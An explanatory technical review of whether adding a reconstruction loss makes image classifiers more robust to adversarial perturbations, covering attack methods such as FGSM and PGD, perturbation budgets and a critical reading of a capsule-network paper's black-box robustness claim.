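# Reconstruction regularisation and adversarial robustness

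## Adversarial attacks and the reconstruction loss

Reconstruction regularisation is a way of training a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images. It adds a second loss to the usual loss for wrong labels. This second loss measures how badly an auxiliary network (the decoder) rebuilds the input from the classifier's internal features. Developers normally discard the decoder after training and keep only the classifier. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, used the method to make a digit classifier encode properties such as stroke width and slant as well as the digit's class.

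Researchers have since asked whether the extra loss also protects against adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier get it wrong. Killian, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Kernelized Capsule Networks* that it does, particularly when the attacker has no access to the network. Most direct tests date from 2018 to 2021 and use small images, mainly from MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes).

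### Perturbations and the budget ε

Random noise rarely changes a good classifier's answer, but a much smaller adversarial perturbation often does, as *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out. The direction of the change therefore matters more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation using a linear unit that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore increases with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

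In a made-up example with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the aligned change shifts the sum by 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.14.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The altered image must also remain a valid image, which is usually ensured by clipping each pixel back into its permitted range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

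A value of ε can't be interpreted without the pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues give ε in whole brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Many later papers divide by 255 so that pixels run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a common CIFAR-10 budget of eight levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues used three scales in one paper. They used ε = 0.25 for MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, with images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. For large photographs they used ε = 0.007, which matched one level of an 8-bit image after their network converted it to real numbers.

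Normalisation is the commonest source of confusion. Before training, developers often subtract the dataset's mean μ from each pixel and divide by its standard deviation σ. A change of ε to a normalised pixel is then a change of σε to the raw one. Killian and colleagues list the constants they use, and these are enough to work out how much an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows under each reading:

| Dataset | σ | ε = 0.3 on raw pixels (0 to 1) | ε = 0.3 on normalised pixels |
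|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3081 | 76.5 of 255 levels | 23.6 levels |
| CIFAR-10 (red channel) | 0.2675 | 76.5 levels | 20.5 levels |
| SVHN | 0.5 | 76.5 levels | 38.3 levels |

Normalisation also changes the valid pixel range. With these constants, a black MNIST pixel becomes −0.42 and a white one 2.82, so an attack that clips normalised pixels to between 0 and 1 cannot represent the original image. In *Disentangled Deep Autoencoding Regularization for Robust Image Classification*, Duan, Min and colleagues (2019) feed normalised CIFAR-10 images to their networks and list budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. The largest budget permits a change of about 0.13 on the raw scale if it applies after normalisation with constants like the ones above, or half the full brightness range if it applies before.

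MNIST papers use large perturbation budgets because the pixels are nearly binary and people can still read a digit with a lot of grey added. At ε = 0.5 on raw pixels, however, an attacker can turn both black and white pixels mid-grey, so the same uniform grey square is within the budget of every image in the dataset. A classifier can give that square only one label, which is wrong for images of the other nine digits. High accuracy at such a budget therefore means that the attack failed to find a perturbation that exists.

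### How the attacks work

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss L on an input x with true label y. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the same loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's problem as finding the change δ within the budget that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y).

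The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε. This would be the best ℓ∞ attack if the loss were linear in the input. In real networks the loss is nonlinear, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a short distance away.

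The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues allows for this by taking many small steps of size α and computing the gradient afresh at each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. In their experiments, α was one brightness level out of 255, and the number of steps was just large enough for the image to reach the ε limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, but writes the clipping as a projection onto the allowed set. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the two methods nearly identical because PGD differs only in starting from a random point within the ε limit. A tester can rerun PGD from many random starting points and keep the worst result for each image.

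Mądry and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 100,000 random starts for each of several images, and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. PGD as people commonly ran it was weaker than this conjecture implied. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the standard classification loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two PGD variants that adapt their own step size with another gradient-based attack and one that needs no gradients, and it has no settings to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences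 and listed more than 120 models according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### What the attacker knows

All the formulas above need the gradient of a network's loss, and threat models differ in which network that is. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target network, including its weights, and differentiates the target's own loss.

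In a transferred attack, the attacker trains or obtains a surrogate network, computes the perturbation on it with FGSM or PGD, and submits the altered image to the target. The formulas are the same except that θ stands for the surrogate's weights instead of the target's. The attack can work because networks with different architectures and training sets often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. Its success depends on the surrogate, and Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose one as similar to the target as possible.

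Query attacks do not compute gradients through either network and rely instead on the target's outputs for chosen inputs. Some need the target's confidence scores, which let the attacker estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. Others need only the final label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. It can find perturbations nearly as small as those found by white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

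Authors use "black-box" for both transferred and query attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises papers for using such words for slightly different threat models, and this also happens in the literature on reconstruction. Killian and colleagues use the term for transferred FGSM attacks. Duan and colleagues use it for both a transferred attack and a query attack that greedily searches over small groups of pixels. A network may resist one type and not the other, so a claim about black-box robustness should specify the type of attack.

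A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including querying the target or training a surrogate. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack. When a paper reports a stronger black-box attack, the usual suspected cause is gradient masking, in which following the target's gradients fails to find adversarial inputs that still exist nearby.

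### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. With several attacks, a strict count treats an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Taking the lowest of the separate accuracies can give a higher figure, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robustness, and a better attack could lower them.

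Attack success rate measures the same thing from the attacker's side, but papers disagree about the denominator. If every test image counts, including those the network gets wrong without any attack, the success rate is simply 100% minus the robust accuracy. Duan and colleagues convert between the two in this way. If only images that the network first labelled correctly count, the success rate is

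1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a network scores 90% on clean images and 45% under attack. The success rate is 55% by the first convention and 50% by the second. The gap widens as clean accuracy falls, which matters on harder datasets and wherever a defence costs clean accuracy.

### The joint loss

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder E that turns an input x into features z = E(x), and a decoder D that turns the features back into an approximate input x̂ = D(z). Reconstruction regularisation attaches a decoder to a classifier so that the two share an encoder. A classification head C, often a single layer, reads the label from the same features z. Training minimises

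L = L_class(C(E(x)), y) + λ · L_rec(D(E(x)), x)

where L_rec is usually a squared difference between the rebuilt and the original pixels, and λ, the reconstruction weight, sets how much that difference counts. With λ = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier.

The head receives a gradient only from L_class, because the rebuilt image does not depend on it. The decoder receives one only from L_rec. The encoder feeds both, so its gradient is a sum:

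∇L (encoder) = ∇L_class (encoder) + λ · ∇L_rec (encoder)

A linear example shows what the second term contains. If the encoder is a matrix W and the decoder is a matrix V, then x̂ = VWx, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to W is 2Vᵀ(x̂ − x)xᵀ. Multiplying by Vᵀ converts the pixel errors x̂ − x into errors in the features, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce them. If the classifier discards information the decoder needs, such as the slant of a stroke, this gradient pushes the encoder to keep it. *Wasserstein Routed Capsule Networks* (2020) describes the same process in a capsule network, where the reconstruction gradients pass back through the whole network and change its features.

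Duan and colleagues justify this pressure by pointing out that many encoders, some of them pathological, fit the training labels equally well. Requiring reconstruction rules out a large share of these encoders, but it may not rule out the ones that are easy to attack, since the loss contains no term for attacks.

After training, the decoder is discarded and the prediction is C(E(x)). The classifier takes no more compute to run than one trained without reconstruction, and a white-box attack differentiates L_class through the encoder and the head alone. Any change in robustness must therefore come from differences in the trained weights.

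Values of λ are not directly comparable between papers. Sabour and colleagues multiply the sum of squared pixel errors by 0.0005, which for a 784-pixel MNIST image is equivalent to multiplying the mean squared error by 0.39. *Attention routing between capsules* (2019) applies a weight of 0.3 to the mean error, which is nearly the same setting on an MNIST-sized image, although the nominal weight is 600 times larger. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a weight of 0.0005 on the sum corresponds to 1.5 on the mean. Duan and colleagues set λ to 1 but do not square the error. The classification losses also differ between papers.

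### Variants of the method

In plain reconstruction, the decoder receives all the features. For example, *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) trains a network on cross-entropy plus λ times a squared reconstruction error, with the expectation that the autoencoder will alter the features the classifier uses.

Class-conditional reconstruction gives the decoder only the features assigned to one class. It comes from capsule networks, which group their units into vectors called capsules. In the digit network of Sabour and colleagues, each of the ten classes has a capsule of 16 numbers. The capsule's length represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction represents the digit's properties. During training, the network sets every capsule to zero except the one for the true class, and a decoder of three fully connected layers reconstructs the image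 from the remaining 16 numbers. The decoder has 1.4 million of the network's 8.2 million parameters.

With this masking, only the capsule for 4 receives a reconstruction gradient on an image of a 4, whereas plain reconstruction updates all ten capsules on every image. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) treat conditional and ordinary reconstruction as separate options, and argue that conditional reconstruction can be useful outside capsule networks. If the decoder is kept after training, it has to use the predicted class because the true class is no longer available, so a wrong prediction yields a picture of the wrong digit.

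Duan and colleagues' version splits the features into an appearance code, which holds texture and background, and a geometric code, which holds shape. One decoder turns the appearance code into an image in a standard pose, and another turns the geometric code into a displacement for each pixel. A warping step moves the pixels by these displacements, and the reconstruction loss compares the result with the input. The split arises without labels because the second decoder can only move pixels. The classifier takes both codes as input. An extended version also trains on stretched and shifted copies of each image and penalises any difference between the appearance codes of the original and the copy.

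Fortified Networks depart further from the basic scheme. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, insert small denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean signal from a noisy one, between the layers of a classifier. At layer k the network takes the hidden activations hₖ, adds random noise nₖ, and passes on the cleaned version Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ)) in place of the original. The full objective is

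L = L_c(y) + L_c(ỹ) + λ_rec · Σₖ L_rec,k + λ_adv · Σₖ L_adv,k

Here L_c(y) is the classification loss on clean inputs and L_c(ỹ) is the loss on adversarial ones. L_rec,k measures how well the autoencoder at layer k restores clean activations, and L_adv,k measures how well it turns the activations of an attacked image back into those of the clean image. The method rebuilds hidden activations rather than pixels, keeps its decoders in use after training, and trains on attacked images. Any gain from a Fortified Network could come from the last two of these, so a fair comparison has to hold them constant.

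### Three neighbouring methods

Several other defences also combine an autoencoder with a classifier, and secondary accounts sometimes run them together with the regulariser.

In purification, an autoencoder cleans each image before passing it to a classifier. The classifier takes the decoder's output as its input, so removing the decoder removes the defence. The autoencoder can be trained with little or no reconstruction loss. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) trains its autoencoder mainly on the classification loss for attacked images, and sets the weight on the reconstruction term to zero for MNIST.

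Reconstruction error can also be used to detect attacks. The system reconstructs each incoming image, measures the distance to the original, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The quality of the detector depends on the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Flagging an image does not correct its label, so evidence that detection works does not show that the classifier has become harder to fool. Detection and robustness are easy to confuse because one decoder can be used for both purposes. Killian and colleagues, for example, train their network with a reconstruction loss and then use the same decoder for detection.

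Pretraining by reconstruction uses the reconstruction and classification losses at different times. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (2024) first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of images, then removes the decoder, adds a classification layer and trains on labels. *FUNN* (2018) freezes the encoder after unsupervised training and fits a classifier to the fixed features. In joint training, the encoder is trained on both losses throughout. Fine-tuning on labels can change the features the encoder learned through reconstruction, while a frozen encoder keeps those features but never adapts to the labels.

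### The data manifold

Explanations of why reconstruction might help usually rely on the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural inputs lie. An MNIST image, for example, has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Almost all of them look like television static, and only a minute fraction look like handwritten digits. One can tilt a 7 a little, thicken it or lengthen its bar, and each small change gives another plausible 7. The images reachable through such changes form a thin, curved sheet in the 784-dimensional space.

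The capsules of Sabour and colleagues give a rough idea of how few directions the sheet of digit images has. When they altered one of the 16 numbers in a digit's capsule and ran the decoder, the output changed in stroke thickness, skew or width, or in a local detail such as the size of the loop in a 6. If 16 of the 784 directions in pixel space were enough to describe how a digit varies, the other 768 would lead off the sheet. Thickening a stroke changes many pixels together but keeps the image on the sheet, while adding faint speckle across the background moves it off. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can use all 784 directions.

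Denoising autoencoders have a precise link to this picture. Lamb and colleagues cite a theorem that, for small noise of variance σ², the correction r(x) − x made by an optimally trained denoiser r satisfies

(r(x) − x) / σ² → ∇ₓ log p(x)  as σ → 0

where p(x) is the probability density of the data. The correction points towards inputs that are more probable, which near the sheet means back towards it. Far from the sheet the guarantee weakens, because training rarely visits such points. Lamb and colleagues place their autoencoders in the hidden layers because they expect the sheet to be flatter there, which would make departures from it easier to detect and undo.

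The theorem covers networks that train on noisy inputs and still apply the correction at test time. A plain reconstruction loss meets neither condition, because the network trains on clean images and the decoder is removed after training. Lamb and colleagues also cite work that found some adversarial examples on the manifold, and a defence that only removed off-manifold changes would leave those in place.

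## The capsule-network experiment behind the black-box claim

The claim that reconstruction regularisation helps most against black-box attacks comes from one sentence in a workshop paper. Killian and colleagues, four researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in 2019. Their main subject was a new output layer for capsule networks, and they took the decoder from earlier designs.

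### Capsules, routing and the decoder

An ordinary convolutional network (an image classifier that slides small learned filters across the picture) outputs one number per class, while the capsule network of Sabour and colleagues outputs one vector per class. It computes these vectors from a lower layer of capsules using a procedure called dynamic routing.

A lower capsule i with output uᵢ first makes a prediction for each class j by multiplying its output by a learned matrix, ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. The capsule for class j then takes a weighted sum of these predictions and squashes it:

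sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ,  vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

Squashing keeps the direction of the sum and brings its length below 1, so the length can represent a probability. A sum of length 3 becomes a vector of length 0.9, and a sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01.

The coupling coefficients cᵢⱼ start out equal, at 0.1 each when there are ten classes. The network then takes the scalar product of each prediction with the resulting class vector, adds it to a running score, and recomputes the coefficients from the scores with a softmax, so that they are positive and sum to 1. If a lower capsule's scalar product is 0.5 for class 4 and zero for every other class, its coefficient for class 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.155 and the rest fall to 0.094. After a few rounds, each lower capsule sends more of its output to the classes for which its predictions agree with those of other capsules.

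The classification loss acts on the lengths of the class vectors. Sabour and colleagues call it a margin loss:

L = Σₖ [ Tₖ · max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − Tₖ) · max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)² ]

where Tₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is exactly zero once the true class has a vector longer than 0.9 and every other class has one shorter than 0.1.

Adding the decoder also made Sabour and colleagues' network more accurate. With three rounds of routing, the error on MNIST fell from 0.35% to 0.25%, averaged over three training runs. With one round, it fell from 0.34% to 0.29%. Their own robustness tests used distorted and overlapping digits and included no adversarial attacks.

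The decoder first appeared in work on attacks a year later, when Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used it to detect attacked images by their reconstruction error. They wrote that capsule networks had proved more robust than convolutional networks to white-box attacks but "as weak as CNNs" against black-box ones, and proposed detection as the remedy. They did not suggest that the reconstruction loss itself made the classifier harder to fool.

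### The three models

Killian and colleagues wanted a capsule network that was more robust and could also signal when it was unsure. They replaced the margin loss with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by similarity: inputs that lie close together get similar scores. Their measure of closeness is

k(x, z) = exp(−γ · ‖I(x) − I(z)‖²)

where I(x) is the full set of capsule outputs for image x (ten vectors of 16 numbers, 160 in all) and γ is a constant. The value is 1 when two images produce identical capsule outputs and falls towards 0 as the outputs diverge. Comparing each new image with the whole training set would take too long, so the model learns 70 reference points and compares with those. A softmax converts the scores into class probabilities. If an image resembles none of the reference points, the average score for every class is close to zero and the probabilities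 come out nearly equal, which a user could read as a warning.

The experiment has three models, and the table gives their accuracy on clean test images.

| Model | Output | Decoder | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | capsule lengths, margin loss | yes | 96.7% | 85.0% | 74.3% |
| KCN-GP | Gaussian process | no | 99.3% | 91.4% | 77.7% |
| KCN (Kernelized Capsule Network) | Gaussian process | yes | 99.4% | 90.6% | 77.6% |

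All three use the same kind of encoder, much smaller than the one in Sabour and colleagues' digit network. Two convolutional layers (with 12 and 16 channels for MNIST, and 64 each for the colour datasets) feed the lower capsules. The kernel sizes and strides that Killian and colleagues list imply that the lower capsules output 256 numbers per image, compared with 9,216 in the earlier network.

The decoder's three fully connected layers expand the 160 capsule numbers to 512, then to 1,024, and finally to one output per pixel value. The reconstruction is class-conditional.

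Killian and colleagues multiply the reconstruction loss by 100 in the KCN's training loss because, they say, the two losses have different scales. This factor is hard to convert into the reconstruction weight λ of other papers, because the conversion depends on how the software scales the classification part. Their formula sums that part over all N training images. With N = 60,000 for MNIST, a factor of 100 on an averaged reconstruction error would amount to 0.0017 per image. If the software averages the classification part instead, the weight is the full 100. They give no factor for the CapsNet.

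### The attack and the claim

Killian and colleagues used only FGSM, at budgets ε from 0 to 1, in both white-box and black-box attacks. For the black-box attack, they transferred adversarial examples from a surrogate, a simple two-layer convolutional network.

They report that the KCN was more robust than the CapsNet against both versions on all three datasets. The sentence about the decoder comes next: "It appears that the ℓ2 reconstruction error serves as an effective regularizer", improving robustness "particularly against black-box attacks". The wording is cautious, and they do not repeat the claim in the abstract or the conclusion, where they credit the added robustness to the Gaussian process.

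### Which comparison isolates the decoder

Only the comparison between KCN and KCN-GP can support that sentence. Both have the Gaussian-process output, but only one was trained with a reconstruction loss. Killian and colleagues say they built KCN-GP to isolate the effect of the Gaussian process, but it can be used just as well to isolate the effect of the decoder.

The decoder barely changed accuracy on clean images. Accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 0.8 on SVHN and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Better clean accuracy alone would therefore not explain a robustness gain in the KCN.

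The paper emphasises the KCN's advantage over the CapsNet, but this result is not evidence about the decoder because both networks have one. They differ in the output layer, the classification loss and perhaps the reconstruction weight. Killian and colleagues did not train a CapsNet without a decoder, which would have shown whether the reconstruction loss also helps a network trained on the margin loss.

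Their CapsNet is also a poor baseline. It misclassified 3.3% of clean MNIST digits, 13 times the error rate Sabour and colleagues had reached. In the same year, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (*On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) trained capsule networks with a margin loss and a decoder to 99.40% accuracy on MNIST, 92.35% on SVHN and 88.21% on CIFAR-10. A network that makes more mistakes on clean images starts lower on a plot of accuracy against ε, so part of the KCN's lead may come from the CapsNet's poor training.

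The white-box attack also treats the two networks differently. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, and the margin loss has zero gradient on an image that the CapsNet classifies with enough confidence. If Killian and colleagues attacked the margin loss directly, as their description implies, FGSM would have left such images unchanged and made the CapsNet look more robust than it was. The transferred attack avoids this problem because the perturbation comes from the surrogate. With a single surrogate per dataset, all three models should have received the same altered images.

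### How much the curves can show

Killian and colleagues report accuracy under attack only as curves, so they published no numbers for how much the decoder added at any budget or how much larger the gain was against the transferred attack. In the text, they compare the KCN with the CapsNet but never state the difference between KCN and KCN-GP under attack.

They also do not mention repeated training runs, so a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two curves is larger than the normal variation between runs. That variation can be large in capsule networks. Gu and colleagues trained a simplified capsule network five times with each kind of reconstruction and tested it on rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. Accuracy was 93.55% with class-conditional reconstruction, 95.09% with plain reconstruction and 93.49% with none, and the runs with class-conditional reconstruction had a spread of ±1.47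 points. Gu and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks from the study because the race between attacks and defences made a firm conclusion difficult.

FGSM is a particularly weak test for a capsule network. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, attacked a capsule network with a decoder on MNIST at ε = 0.3. FGSM, which takes a single step, made the network misclassify 11% of the images, while PGD, with 1,000 small steps, made it misclassify 99%. Killian and colleagues ran no iterative attack, white-box or transferred, so their curves could look much the same whether a network had few adversarial inputs nearby or many that a single step misses.

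The surrogate was also weak. It had two layers and no capsules, and Killian and colleagues do not report its accuracy. A perturbation from a network more similar to the capsule networks would probably transfer better, and might transfer equally well to KCN and KCN-GP.

Killian and colleagues do not say whether ε applies before or after normalisation, and the difference is large at ε = 1, the top of their range. On raw pixels, ε = 1 allows any image to become any other. On normalised pixels, it allows a change of about 79 brightness levels out of 255 on MNIST, 68 in the red channel of CIFAR-10 and 128 on SVHN. Under either reading, the SVHN curves extend to budgets at which an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square, so high accuracy at those budgets reflects only the weakness of FGSM.

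### The numbers on detection

The only tabulated results on attacked images are for detecting the attacks. Killian and colleagues tested two possible signs of an attack, the reconstruction error and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class and 2.30 when it spreads it evenly over ten. They scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one, so a useless signal scores 0.5.

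| Model and signal | MNIST white / black | SVHN white / black | CIFAR-10 white / black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet, reconstruction error | 0.862 / 0.834 | 0.891 / 0.881 | 0.807 / 0.799 |
| KCN, reconstruction error | 0.907 / 0.916 | 0.927 / 0.923 | 0.892 / 0.935 |
| KCN, entropy | 0.781 / 0.713 | 0.795 / 0.813 | 0.706 / 0.784 |
| KCN-GP, entropy | 0.886 / 0.863 | 0.569 / 0.676 | 0.758 / 0.684 |

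The last two rows isolate the effect of the decoder. With the reconstruction loss, entropy became a better signal in three cases (both attacks on SVHN and the transferred attack on CIFAR-10) and a worse one in the other three (both attacks on MNIST and the white-box attack on CIFAR-10). The decoder did not consistently help more against the transferred attack, and on MNIST it did more harm against that attack than against the white-box one.

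These figures cannot replace the missing robust accuracies. A network that still labelled attacked images correctly and confidently would have low entropy on them and therefore a low AUC, so the AUC may fall whether robustness rises or falls. The entropies are also very small before any attack. The KCN's average on clean CIFAR-10 images is 0.061, about the entropy of a 99-to-1 split between two classes, although the network misclassifies more than a fifth of those images.

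### Did the CIFAR-10 decoder learn to reconstruct?

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the KCN's average reconstruction error is 0.977, compared with 0.455 for the CapsNet. On SVHN the figures are 0.220 and 0.114, and on MNIST they are nearly equal, at 0.339 and 0.349. Killian and colleagues describe these figures as average ℓ2 errors but do not state their units.

The reconstruction error can naturally be read as the mean squared error per normalised pixel value. Normalisation gives CIFAR-10 pixels a variance of about 1, so a decoder that ignored its input and always produced the average colour would have an error of about 1. On that reading, the KCN's decoder accounted for roughly 2% of the variation between pixels, and the CapsNet's for more than half. This comparison does not work for SVHN, because its normalisation constants rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 without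 setting the variance to 1.

If this reading is right, the KCN's features on CIFAR-10 held almost nothing that its decoder could use to rebuild the image. In the usual argument for reconstruction regularisation, robustness comes from features that preserve the image, but such features could hardly explain a gain on this dataset. The reconstruction loss might still have changed the encoder in another way, for instance by disturbing early training.

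Two other results in the paper fit this reading badly. Killian and colleagues say the KCN's sample reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images show colours and colour gradients, which a decoder stuck near the average could not produce. The KCN's reconstruction error also separated attacked from clean CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of up to 0.935. If the decoder's output were constant, an FGSM perturbation of 0.3 per normalised pixel would add only about 0.3² = 0.09 to an error near 1, and natural differences in contrast between photographs would easily hide that. The error may therefore be in some other unit, or the few reconstructions shown may be unrepresentative.

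### Later tests that come close

The comparison between KCN and KCN-GP seems to have no published replication. Later experiments with transferred attacks on capsule networks do not settle whether its result holds, because every possible control network in them either also has a decoder or differs from the capsule network in several other ways.

Michels and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made to fool capsule networks also fooled ordinary convolutional networks, and vice versa. Images from the Boundary Attack fooled the other architecture in 9% to 26% of cases across four datasets. These low rates are unsurprising because the attack stops just past the decision boundary of the network it targets. All the capsule networks were trained with the reconstruction loss, so the experiment can't be used to estimate what that loss contributed.

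Qin and colleagues used a stronger transferred attack than Killian and colleagues had. They ran PGD on MNIST, generating the adversarial images on a freshly trained network with the same architecture as the target. They tested three networks with the same number of parameters. The transferred attack made the capsule network misclassify 8.5% of images, a convolutional network with class-conditional reconstruction 32.6%, and a convolutional network with plain reconstruction 27.6%. White-box PGD succeeded on at least 99% of images for each. All three networks had learned to reconstruct their inputs, so a reconstruction loss cannot explain why the capsule network resisted the transferred attack so much better. Class-conditional reconstruction does not explain it either, since the convolutional network that used it did slightly worse than the one with plain reconstruction.

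## Other classifiers trained with a reconstruction loss

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a reconstruction loss is to train the same network with and without it, then attack both. Most experiments also change the architecture or train on attacked images, so part of the reported gain may come from those changes.

### Changing only the reconstruction weight

*Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (Kim et al., 2020) reports the most direct test, on MNIST. The network has a convolutional encoder and uses plain reconstruction, and only λ varies. The table gives accuracy under attack for three values of λ, with ε in brightness levels out of 255.

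| Attack | ε | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20 | 63.73% | 69.07% | 72.48% |
| FGSM | 50 | 9.3% | 11.96% | 13.52% |
| PGD | 20 | 28.78% | 36.53% | 39.86% |
| PGD | 50 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.51% |

Accuracy rises with λ in every row. The largest gain is 11 percentage points, against PGD at 20 levels (0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1), and most of it comes from raising λ from 0 to 1. At 50 levels, all three networks fail against PGD. The best labels about 51 of the 10,000 test digits correctly, compared with 2 for the network without reconstruction. MNIST papers commonly use a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 levels, so the reconstruction loss stops helping well below the usual budget.

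Kim and colleagues report that accuracy under attack fell overall once λ passed 4, but they give no figures for those settings. They suggest that classification had by then become too low a priority.

Kim and colleagues also tried a second way of mixing the losses. In each training step, the network first reduced the classification loss and then reduced the reconstruction loss γ times. Accuracy under FGSM at 20 levels rose from 63.73% with γ = 0 to 69.02% with γ = 1 and 70.26% with γ = 2, and larger values again lowered accuracy. The similar result makes it less likely that the gain depends on a lucky choice of weight. However, the λ = 0 and γ = 0 columns contain the same FGSM figures, so both comparisons apparently use the same baseline network. If that network was unusually fragile, both gains would look too large. They report no repeated runs and no clean accuracy for these networks.

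Their explanation is that adversarial perturbations exploit information about the class, so an autoencoder should react less to them because it learns its features without that information. This applies more naturally to an autoencoder trained alone. In the joint network, the same features are also used to predict the label, and the attack follows the gradient along the path from the input through those features to the label.

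A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee robustness. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) proves this with a constructed example, for an autoencoder that processes inputs before a pre-trained model classifies them. The data are well-separated points, and the classifier gives the correct label a high probability on clean inputs and a low one on perturbed inputs. The autoencoder has zero reconstruction error on clean inputs and almost zero on attacked ones, yet classification under attack is poor. The classifier is contrived, but the example shows that any general theorem deriving robust classification from good reconstruction needs a further assumption about the classifier.

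### Dividing up a much larger gain

Duan and colleagues reported far bigger effects in 2019. Their decoder separates shape from appearance, as described earlier. Their baseline has four convolutional layers and the same architecture as their model's classifier. They trained neither network on attacked images. They also tested their model without the warping step, which leaves an ordinary reconstruction loss. The table gives FGSM's success rates on MNIST, where lower is better for the defender.

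| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reconstruction | 76.3% | 89.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Plain reconstruction | 11.5% | 24.1% | 43.8% | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Reconstruction with the shape–appearance split | 8.8% | 12.3% | 16.2% | 25.8% | 38.5% |

Duan and colleagues conclude from the lower two rows that separating shape from appearance is essential. The top two rows, however, show that plain reconstruction accounts for much of the fall in success rate: 64.8 of 67.5 points at ε = 0.1, 52.9 of 80.5 at ε = 0.3, and about half at ε = 0.5. Separating shape from appearance therefore matters mainly at large budgets.

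These gains are hard to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues, because both groups used MNIST, a convolutional encoder and nominally the same method. With plain reconstruction, Duan and colleagues' network had 75.9% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of about 0.2, while Kim and colleagues' λ = 4 network had 13.52%.

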